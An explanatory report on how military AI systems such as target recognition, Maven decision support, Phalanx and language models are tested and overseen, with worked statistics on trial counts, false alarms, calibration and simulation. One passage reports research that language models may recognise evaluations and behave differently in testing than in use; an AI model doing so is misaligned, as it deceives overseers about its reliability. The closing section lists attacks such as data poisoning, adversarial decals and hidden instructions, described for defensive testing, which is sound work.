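# Testing and Human Oversight of Military AI Under Time Pressure and Enemy Interference

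## Which military AI systems are at issue, and what makes them hard to test and supervise

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, rank threats, plan attacks and guide weapons. Much of it is now trained on data rather than written out rule by rule. Some of it runs inside drones or missiles, and some runs on servers in a headquarters, where it sorts intelligence for officers who then choose what to strike. Armed forces depend on test and evaluation and on human oversight, both of which are difficult in war. Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for its purpose. Human oversight is the ability of people to set limits on a system, understand what it is doing, and stop or correct it in time to affect the outcome.

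The United States publishes detailed rules on military AI and is now rewriting them. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay". It also requires testing, keeps commanders accountable, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy that has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. That deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to work from.

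### Four kinds of system

Target recognition software picks out vehicles, ships, radars or people in video, radar and other sensor data. It is already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The drones that Ukraine sent against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, carried this kind of software. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision and keep adjusting their flight after losing the radio signal, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security.

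A decision support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a digital map and targeting platform made by Palantir. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable funding. Every US regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for its article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in this year's war with Iran.

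Some defensive weapons fire by themselves while a person watches. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. In its automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at them without waiting for an order, though the crew can make it hold fire. Phalanx is decades old and relies little on modern machine learning, but it is included here because it shows the problem of supervision in its simplest form, with only seconds for the crew to decide whether to stop it.

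The newest military AI systems are language models, the general-purpose models behind commercial chatbots. They can work as assistants, which summarise reports and answer questions, or as agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with many steps. Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly built into Maven, according to the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways). Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that American forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

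These kinds of system overlap, most obviously when Maven includes a language model. A component built for general use is then part of a system that helps to choose targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that anyone has tested such commercial models enough for that job.

### From detection to assessment

US forces commonly divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps, together called the kill chain.

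| Step | What happens | Where AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up a possible target | Target recognition flags it in imagery, video or radar data |
| Fix | Analysts establish what it is and where | Target recognition; decision support that combines several sources |
| Track | Sensors follow it as it moves | Target recognition; the tracking software of defensive weapons |
| Target | A commander decides whether to strike, and with what | Decision support ranks targets, proposes weapons and estimates civilian harm; language models summarise and draft options |
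| Engage | A weapon strikes | Defensive weapons fire; recognition software steers some munitions over the last stretch |
| Assess | Analysts judge the result and whether to strike again | Target recognition can compare images; language models can summarise reports |

A Phalanx gun goes from the first step through the fifth in seconds. Decision-support software is slower and has a smaller influence at each of several points. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical but realistic case in which analysts ask a system for targets in their area. The system combines intercepted enemy calls, satellite images of hidden vehicles and civilians' social media posts about troop movements. It returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then suggests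 that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again for options using only weapons already in the area. The one munition available has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its damage estimate. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance of losing the target against the greater risk to civilians.

People make every formal decision in that story, but software produces the order of the list, the confidence levels and the damage estimate. The riskiest change of plan also comes when people have the least time to check it.

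Assessment gets less attention than the steps before it and deserves more. Suppose recognition software mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher, and the same software then analyzes the images taken after the strike. The record will list one launcher as destroyed, and anyone who later uses it to judge how well the system works will count a mistake as a success.

### What testers examine

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. For target recognition, testers might run the software on several thousand labelled images and count how many tanks it finds and how many tractors it mislabels as tanks. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the mission with the system under realistic conditions. An ordinary crew uses it at night and in bad weather, against an opponent with decoys and jammers. Software that passes the developmental test can still fail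 the operational one if the crew misreads the display.

The White House memorandum defines reliability as performance as required "under given conditions". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the conditions for which the system was intended. Testers can check reliability against a list of given conditions, but they cannot list every circumstance that robustness covers.

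The four kinds of system also differ in how easily testers can check their outputs. Testers can verify whether an image contains a tank, and a navy can fire target missiles at its own defensive guns on a range, but there is no reference answer for a ranked list of targets. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do. It finds that there are neither accurate models nor directly observed data for predicting human behavior, and that some uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do next will remain however good the software becomes. Language models also accept almost any request, so the range of uses to test has no clear limit. CSET warns that they can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it.

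The software also changes. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that other units study the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and engineers develop decision support tools together. This probably produces tools that soldiers can use, but it also means that a program may change within a month of being tested, and the test result applies only to the earlier version.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

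Directive 3000.09, published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in by itself after launch still belongs here if a person chose what it should hit.
- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
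- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx fits this description.

The policy does not ban any of these categories. When the Pentagon issued the current text, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023). These requirements cover approval and testing, and they aim to prevent unintended engagements, meaning uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including excessive collateral damage. A weapon must keep that risk to an acceptable level and still do its job.

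The categories are less clear in practice than in their definitions. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank in general. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person selected those targets.

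Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive says an operator must approve each attack, which makes them semi-autonomous in practice. Reports about Russia's V2U drone conflict. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, but elsewhere in the same paper it describes Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems. An older and firmer case is the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. That arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition.

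Public debate mostly uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to select the target or approve the attack, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it, as in the operator-supervised category. American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander may exercise that judgement beforehand by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target. Allies use similar phrases, such as Britain's "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, an Australian Army website, presents alongside the American and NATO wording. Governments and campaigners dispute how much control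 any of these phrases requires.

Congress may narrow the American position. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. Military doctrine may be moving the other way. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software vendor's blog post, relays a Bloomberg report on joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April and has not released. By this account, commanders would supervise strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes with only seconds to do so. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint doctrine has changed. The Air Force has added the joint updates, including 50 revised definitions, to its own targeting doctrine, along with recent changes to dynamic targeting, which deals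 with targets identified too late for the planned cycle. The only account of the human role is second-hand and should carry little weight until the text is public.

### Why decision support falls outside the weapons rules

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a planning program on a headquarters server. Yet the functions it lists for semi-autonomous weapons include drawing an operator's attention to potential targets and setting priorities among selected ones. The directive therefore requires tests of software that does these things inside a weapon, but not of software that does much the same on a planner's laptop.

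The exclusion rests on the idea that a person still decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call that a flawed presumption, because the software shapes the choice before the person reaches it. An officer who reads a list of 20 targets can reject any of them, but cannot easily notice a target that the software left out, or a school that it labelled a barracks because of an old map. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an American information operations officer, sees a related danger in the Iran war. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, he writes that reviewers may come to validate the model's logic instead of challenging it.

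The 2023 directive requires developmental and operational testing of weapons that incorporate AI. NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore too sweeping when it describes the directive as not covering the use of AI or specific tests for it. The law of war and the rules of engagement also bind the officer who approves a strike, whatever software was involved. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. There is still no rule written for the point where a recommendation turns into a strike.

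Two proposals would supply one. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon extend its policies to AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. It lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. CSIS would redefine an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without a human operator. The House wording also covers systems that inform a human decision, which is the use that matters most today. Maven is such a system, as the Pentagon describes its use, so the CSIS definition, read literally, would exclude it.

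There are reasons for caution about both congressional restrictions and broad definitions of the systems they cover. William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part would be loosening restrictions in time as the tools improve. A broad phrase such as "materially influence" could also cover a lot of ordinary software, including programs that forecast the weather over a target.

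### Three pressures, and how they compound

Data in war is usually incomplete. Sensors miss things and reports arrive late. Records of past combat are also few, so a model may have been trained on examples that bear little resemblance to the combat in which it is used.

An enemy can also deliberately make these systems fail. The directive's list of causes of failure includes jamming, which drowns out signals; spoofing, which feeds in false ones; decoys; and cyber-attacks, including those made through the supply chain.

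Operators are short of time partly because weapons move fast and partly because many arrive at once. Even a slow drone leaves them little time to think if it arrives with 50 others. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day.

These pressures compound one another. Suppose a missile is flying towards a ship at 300 metres a second, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. The ship's radar normally detects it 24 kilometres away, 80 seconds before impact. Processing, communication and the defensive shot take 30 seconds, which leaves a time budget of 50 seconds for human judgement. If the enemy jams the radar so that it detects the missile only at 12 kilometres, impact is 40 seconds away. The other steps still take 30 seconds, so the crew has 10. Halving the detection range has cut the time for judgement by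 four fifths. Jamming has also shortened the radar track, so the crew has less evidence for deciding whether the object is a missile at all.

Jamming can cut off human supervision entirely. Most drones need a constant radio link to a human operator, and without it they crash or drift off course. This gives militaries a strong reason to let drones select targets on their own. Jamming also prevents a person supervising by radio, or "on the loop", from intervening just when interference makes a mistake more likely.

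Separate trials can therefore all go well and still mislead testers. If one trial measures the radar software under jamming without time pressure, and another measures the crew under time pressure with a clear radar picture, neither tests how the crew performs with only 10 seconds and an incomplete radar track.

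## How much testing is enough when data are incomplete

Testers can run a military AI system in only a small share of the situations it will meet in war. What they learn depends on which situations they pick, how often they repeat them, and how closely the test data resemble the data in the field. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the main advice for developmental testers. Manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

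### The steps of a sound test

Testing starts with the declared operating conditions, a written list of the places, weather, sensors, targets and interference for which the system is tested and approved. For a drone that searches for armoured vehicles, the list might specify farmland in summer, daylight, heights of 200 to 800 metres, a working colour camera, and vehicles at least half in view. A commander must be able to check each entry before launch, so "normal weather" is too vague.

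Engineers write similar lists for aircraft, and inside those limits an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly. They know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. Testers of a trained model have no such knowledge to guide them. The Department of Defense explains in its guidebook that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and that bad results can be scattered through the middle of the range instead of at its edges. The list therefore records the conditions that testers have tried, and a system can still fail between two points at which it passed.

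Testers then decide what counts as a failure and how heavily to weigh it. An accuracy score counts mistaking a tank for a different tank and mistaking a bus for a tank as one error each, though the second could kill everyone on the bus. The guidebook describes a chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for a high probability of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, which increases false alarms, and troops may end up with a detector they cannot use. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly cautions that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations. Averages can also mislead when the output is a number, such as a target's coordinates. A model's errors often do not follow the bell curve that standard statistics assume, so a system with a typical error of five metres may occasionally be wrong by 500.

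Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and three sensor states make 180 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, reduces the number of tests needed. About 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, such as fog with forest, though not every group of three. But standard designs of this kind tend to make a model look more predictable than it is, because they assume that performance between two tested points resembles the results at those points. The guidebook therefore recommends a separate search for the worst cases, in which each result determines the next test. If recognition gets worse as the sun drops, testers keep trying lower sun angles until it fails. Developers can learn a lot from such failures but can't estimate a failure rate from them, because the testers deliberately searched for conditions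 that cause failure.

Systems need separate tests for missing data. Testers take scenes that the system handled correctly and rerun them with one change, such as a lower resolution, a frozen frame, a radar feed that arrives ten seconds late, or no feed at all. Because nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the degraded or missing input. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, treats sensor noise, data dropouts and faulty equipment as normal in any sensing system. It finds that theory does not yet explain well how many AI models behave under these conditions, and that the failures are often brittle and counterintuitive. Testers should also remove inputs in combination, because smoke can blind a camera and a laser rangefinder together, and an opponent trying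 to deceive the system will choose the worst combination.

Testers should report results separately for each condition. Suppose a system finds the target in 882 of 900 trials on clear days and in 60 of 100 trials in smoke. The overall rate of 94% describes neither condition, and a commander about to attack through smoke needs to know that the rate in smoke is 60%.

### How many clean trials a claim requires

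Suppose that a system fails in any one trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent and typical of the conditions of use. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, testers who have seen no failures can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the number of trials they need:

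n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) is about 2,994.2. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good approximation.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
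| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A system can still pass after one failure, but the number of trials required rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. Good systems will also often fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need either a much better system or a much longer test.

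The formula requires independent trials, which are harder to obtain than they seem. Thirty flights that each yield 100 video frames produce 3,000 images, but frames from one flight share the same light, terrain and vehicles. If the correlation between results within a flight is 0.5, a standard correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, giving the equivalent of about 59 independent trials. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of about 5%, but not a lower one.

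Rare conditions are the hardest to test adequately. Suppose snow and fog occur together in 1% of missions. A random sample of 2,995 missions then includes about 30 with both, and 30 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. The system could fail in nearly one such mission in ten and still keep its overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Testers can fix this by sampling rare conditions more heavily than they occur, but this requires more trials. Proving a rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for all 180 combinations in the earlier example would take 539,100 clean runs. That many live flights would be infeasible. Running that many tests on stored images may be feasible, but would not test the sensor, the aircraft or the crew.

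Software changes add to the testing required. Retraining can alter a model's answers to any input, so earlier test results remain valid only if testers can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed. There are also many systems to test. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

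Besides trials, evidence can come from formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property for every input in a range. The guidebook cites a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. A proof also needs an exact statement of the property. Engineers can write one for "the gun never points at the ship's own bridge", but nobody can for "this image shows a tank".

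### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when real threats are rare. In this example, 50 of 10,000 objects are threats. With clear sensors, the detector catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. With degraded sensors, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%. The table gives the expected results.

| | Clear sensors | Degraded sensors |
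|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 47.5 | 35 |
| Threats missed | 2.5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 199 | 497.5 |
| All alerts | 246.5 | 532.5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 19.3% | 6.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 94.9% |

Even in good conditions, about four alerts in five are wrong. Degraded sensors make each alert less reliable and more than double the number of alerts, so analysts have less time for each one.

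None of this is visible from accuracy alone, because software that never raised an alert would be 99.5% accurate here, higher than the real detector in both conditions. The guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless. It recommends reporting precision, the share of alerts that are real, alongside recall, the share of threats detected. But precision depends on how common threats are in the test. If testers use equal numbers of threats and harmless objects, the same detector with the same clear sensors has a precision of 98%. A test report that gives precision without the proportion of threats in the test could badly mislead a commander.

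Setting a stricter threshold for alerts reduces false alarms but misses more threats. If a stricter setting detects 85% of threats and wrongly flags 0.5% of other objects, it misses 7.5 threats and raises about 50 false alarms, compared with 2.5 and 199 for the original setting. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the stricter setting does less harm, with 125 points against 224. If a miss is 100 times as bad, as it might be for a ship under missile attack, the original setting does less harm, with 449 points against 800. Engineers cannot choose between these weights on technical grounds, so commanders have to set them. They should do so before the test, when nobody yet knows which choice would let the system pass.

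### Confidence levels and when to withhold an answer

Many systems attach a confidence level to each result. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 objects it labels "tank, 90%" are tanks.

To measure calibration, testers sort results into groups by stated confidence and count how many in each group were correct. Imagine 1,000 results:

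| Stated confidence | Results | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 320 (80%) | 10 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 (65%) | 5 points |
| 50% | 300 | 150 (50%) | 0 points |

Weighting each group's gap by the group's share of the results gives an expected calibration error of 5.5 percentage points. Testers should repeat this for each condition, since a model can be well calibrated in daylight and badly overconfident in fog. They should also look at the most confident group on its own, because people are most likely to act on those results. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers the validation of predicted probabilities.

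Calibration can fail even when the sensors work perfectly. Suppose developers train a model on images, half of which show tanks, and the model is well calibrated on those images. In the field, only one object in 200 is a tank. If nothing else has changed, an object that the model gives a 90% chance of being a tank now has about a 4% chance of being one. Developers can correct for this, but only if they know roughly how common tanks are where the system will operate. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because a system that gave every object there a 0.5% chance of being a tank would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish tanks from anything else.

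A confidence level is useful for safety when it determines whether the system withholds an answer. If the system in the table answered only at 90% confidence, it would answer 400 of 1,000 cases and get 20% of those wrong, compared with 33.5% if it always answered. A test report needs to give both the error rate among the answers and the share of cases withheld, because developers can make almost any system look accurate by letting it answer only the easy cases. The share withheld will probably rise in bad conditions, and a system that withholds most answers in those conditions is of little help there, even if it is safe.

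Low confidence should not be the only trigger for a handover, because a model can be very confident about an object unlike anything in its training data. The guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor decides whether to use the model or a simpler, more dependable backup. The monitor might check whether the situation was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen there, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. Testing must then also show that the monitor recognises bad cases in real time, that the switch happens fast enough, and that the backup is good enough to take over. If the backup is a person, the switch uses up some of the time that person has to respond. Handing over a doubtful radar track ten seconds before impact would not help much, even if the system followed its rule.

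Old and missing records need rules too, particularly in decision support. A truck's recorded position may be useless after ten minutes, whereas a building's purpose can stay the same for years and then change in a week. Each record therefore needs a date, a source and a maximum age for its type, after which the software should treat the information as unknown. It should also treat missing information as unknown. If a database lists no hospital at an address, that may only mean that nobody has checked. Testers can age records, delete fields and add contradictions, then check whether the system lowers its confidence, shows the gap to the user or carries on as before. They should not delete records purely at random, because information in war tends to go missing where the fighting is heaviest, which is also where commanders most need it.

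### When the field differs from the test data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Inputs may look different because of snow or a new camera. Targets may become rarer, as in the tank example. The meaning of an input may also change, as when an army starts mounting rocket launchers on ordinary farm trucks.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says deployed models will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. In its simplest example, a model mislabels an object it has never seen. This error is far more serious when the label feeds a decision about a target. Testers need to find out how much performance drops when this happens and whether anyone would notice.

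An ordinary test may not reveal gaps in the data. Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and test the model on it afterwards. But both parts come from the same archive, so if the archive contains only summer images, a model that performs badly in winter can still score well. Manual 5000.101 therefore requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that testers do not show to the developers. The set must include familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples and allow for erroneous inputs. The Department of Defense also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the environment in which the system will operate.

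Including unfamiliar cases in tests is a real safeguard, but testers can include only the kinds they think of. Armies also have few images of an opponent's newest equipment, particularly as it looks in wartime. One partial remedy is to hold back whole categories of data from training. For example, developers train the software on five regions and testers use a sixth, then they repeat the exercise with a different region held back each time. The spread of results gives a rough idea of how much performance might drop in a new region, but conditions in the next war may differ from those in all six regions more than the regions differ from one another.

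Once a system is in use, software can compare recent inputs with the training data and raise a warning when they diverge. The guidebook notes that this may require recording equipment that no single mission needs. The warning does not show whether the system's answers have become worse. To find that out, someone has to establish what the objects really were, which can be slow or impossible behind enemy lines. The National Academies add that many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models rely on a constant, fast data connection, which forward units often will not have.

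### Language models

Testing rules are least developed for language models. Manual 5000.101, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, and says it will be updated once test procedures mature. The February 2025 guidebook describes generative AI testing as being in its infancy and leaves fuller treatment to later editions. Armed forces have used language models without waiting for these updates. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury.

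A language model can give different answers to the same question. Testers should therefore ask each question many times, reword it, and change the order of the attached reports, then record how often the conclusion changes. One good answer is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model has a 5% chance of error each time and 20 officers ask it the same question, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

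The variation gets worse when information arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into fragments, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess early at what was missing and then stick with the guess. The tasks were civilian and today's models are much stronger, so the drop may not be the same size for current models on military tasks. The design is still worth copying, because intelligence reports also arrive in fragments.

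Models can also answer questions when they lack the information to do so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including questions with no known answer, a false premise or missing details. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made the models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. These models too are old, but the result is a reason to test separately whether a model withholds an answer when it should, because a model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at recognising the ones it cannot solve.

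Language models may also recognise when they are being tested, as Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), so they may behave differently in a trial than in use.

### Checking simulations against live trials

Simulation can provide thousands of trials and cover situations too dangerous or too large to stage, such as an attack by 200 drones. But a simulated trial counts as evidence only to the extent that the simulation matches reality, and testers need live trials to establish how well it does.

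The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the rules for validating a simulation. The team first states what the simulation is for, which conditions it covers and how much error is acceptable. It then predicts the results of live trials, runs the trials under matching conditions and compares the results with the predictions. The team may use the live results to improve the simulation, but it must then run new trials to validate it, because it may not validate a simulation with data used to build it.

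A test team has to work out in advance how many live trials are enough. Suppose a simulation predicts that a drone will detect 92% of vehicles in fog. If the drone detects four out of five in live trials, the team has learned little, because a result that low or lower would occur about a third of the time even if the prediction were right. If the drone detects 30 out of 40, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the simulation's prediction is too high.

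More simulated runs reduce random error but not systematic error. If the simulated fog is too thin, even a million runs will give a precise but wrong answer. According to the guidebook, trained models are especially vulnerable to this problem because they can respond to image features that people would consider irrelevant. Simulated fog can look perfect to an engineer and still differ from real fog in a way that affects the software. The guidebook also advises running the system's actual software on its intended processors, since any substitute may hide important failures. To do this, the government must have bought the rights to the software.

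The hardest cases are those in conditions that the live data don't cover. A Department of Defense memo, since replaced by Manual 5000.102, called it "extremely dangerous" to extend a simulation into conditions significantly different from those in which it had been validated. The manual also accepts that a lack of live data may rule a simulation out, but it allows some extrapolation based on physical law if the team understands the limits and quantifies the uncertainty. Physical law is a good guide to how a missile flies at an untested height but not to how a neural network will interpret an unfamiliar vehicle, so this exception should rarely apply to the AI itself. For trained models, simulation is probably more useful for finding failures and choosing live trials than for proving that failures are rare.

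### What the official guidance leaves open

The February 2025 guidebook recommends that testers get involved early, measure average and worst-case performance separately, and check that the data suit the mission and that developers are pursuing the right measures. It also recommends data cards, which record a dataset's source, when and why it was collected, and its known limits. But when the guidebook came out, the Pentagon had issued no official guidance on validating such data, and the armed services had published no procedures for validating the models. The Department of Defense (2025) published a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to define what makes a test adequate and gives examples of measures, but it doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate.

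The National Academies asked the Air Force to make the question of how much testing is enough an early priority for a new senior official in charge of AI testing. They did not give a figure. In their view, the answer will always depend on context, including the urgency of the need, the maturity of the technology, how far a new version differs from the old one, and the risks of acting and of not acting. They also asked for requirements that testers can verify and for independent teams that attack the systems, and they found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

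It is reasonable not to set one number for every system, because software that sorts photographs for an analyst does not need the same evidence as software that steers a warhead. But each programme can still write down a number for its own context. A usable requirement specifies the failure, the highest acceptable rate, the level of confidence, the conditions and the software version. An example that testers can check and a commander can understand is "Mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, with 95% confidence, in daylight and light rain, version 4.2."

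In its early years, Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven system, had no formal performance requirements for its models. Users accepted a model mainly when they and the developers agreed that it did well enough under operational conditions, compared with existing methods that did not use AI. This comparison addresses a fair objection to strict failure rates, that people make mistakes too. If analysts working alone miss 20% of vehicles and the software misses 10%, waiting for near-perfect software would leave more vehicles undetected in the meantime. The comparison has to cover the same conditions for both, including bad ones, and count false alarms as well as misses. Software that beats analysts on clear video may do worse than them when half the frames are missing, and an average over both conditions would not show this.

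## Testing against an opponent who adapts

The sampling methods described so far estimate how often a system fails across the conditions it is likely to meet, but an opponent will try to choose those conditions. Suppose recognition software fails only on vehicles under one type of camouflage net, which make up 1% of the test images. The software scores 99%. If the enemy can put that net over every vehicle, the software will miss almost all of them. The 99% was a sound estimate of average performance, but it no longer applies to the images the software receives.

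More tests of the same kind would not have helped. A random sample ten times as large would still have given a score of about 99%, with a smaller margin of error.

To state the difference exactly, let p(x) be the share of missions in which condition x occurs, and f(x) the system's chance of failure in that condition. Average risk weights each failure rate by how common the condition is:

average risk = Σ p(x) × f(x)

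Worst-case risk ignores how common a condition normally is. If A is the set of conditions that the opponent can create, worst-case risk is the highest failure rate in that set:

worst-case risk = max f(x), over all x in A

For the nets, average risk is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or 1%, and worst-case risk is 100%. The set A depends on the opponent's money, time, skill and access, so worst-case risk has no definite value until testers state their assumptions about these. If the opponent had no limits, worst-case risk would be close to 100% for any system, because the opponent could destroy the sensor.

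Testers can seldom calculate the worst case, so they have to search for it. The best attack they find shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. A failed search proves little, because the testers may have searched badly. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) used patterned roof decals to attack image-recognition networks in simulation. One network looked immune because the attack succeeded on only 0.5% of vehicle images, compared with 0.3% for a decal with no optimised pattern. The researchers then discovered that their optimisation had gone wrong, and after they fixed it the success rate rose to 5.9%.

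Mathematical proofs can set an upper limit on the damage from some attacks, such as any change inside a patch of a given size. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study cited earlier, finds that such proofs have covered only restricted cases, with reduced performance and more computing time, though newer designs do better. The chapter also notes that Directive 3000.09 requires evaluation under realistic conditions "including potential adversary action". That phrase does not specify an opponent or a budget, so each test team must specify both.

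### What the opponent has to reach

Kinds of interference differ most in the access they require.

| What the opponent reaches | Typical interference | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Decoys, camouflage, smoke, printed patterns | Field trials with real objects at real distances |
| The signal | Jamming and spoofing of sensors or radio links | Trials on a range with transmitters |
| The training data | Poisoning, meaning altered examples or labels that teach the model a fault | Checks on where data came from; planted faults |
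| The model's inputs | Crafted image files; instructions hidden in text | Altered inputs in an isolated copy of the system |
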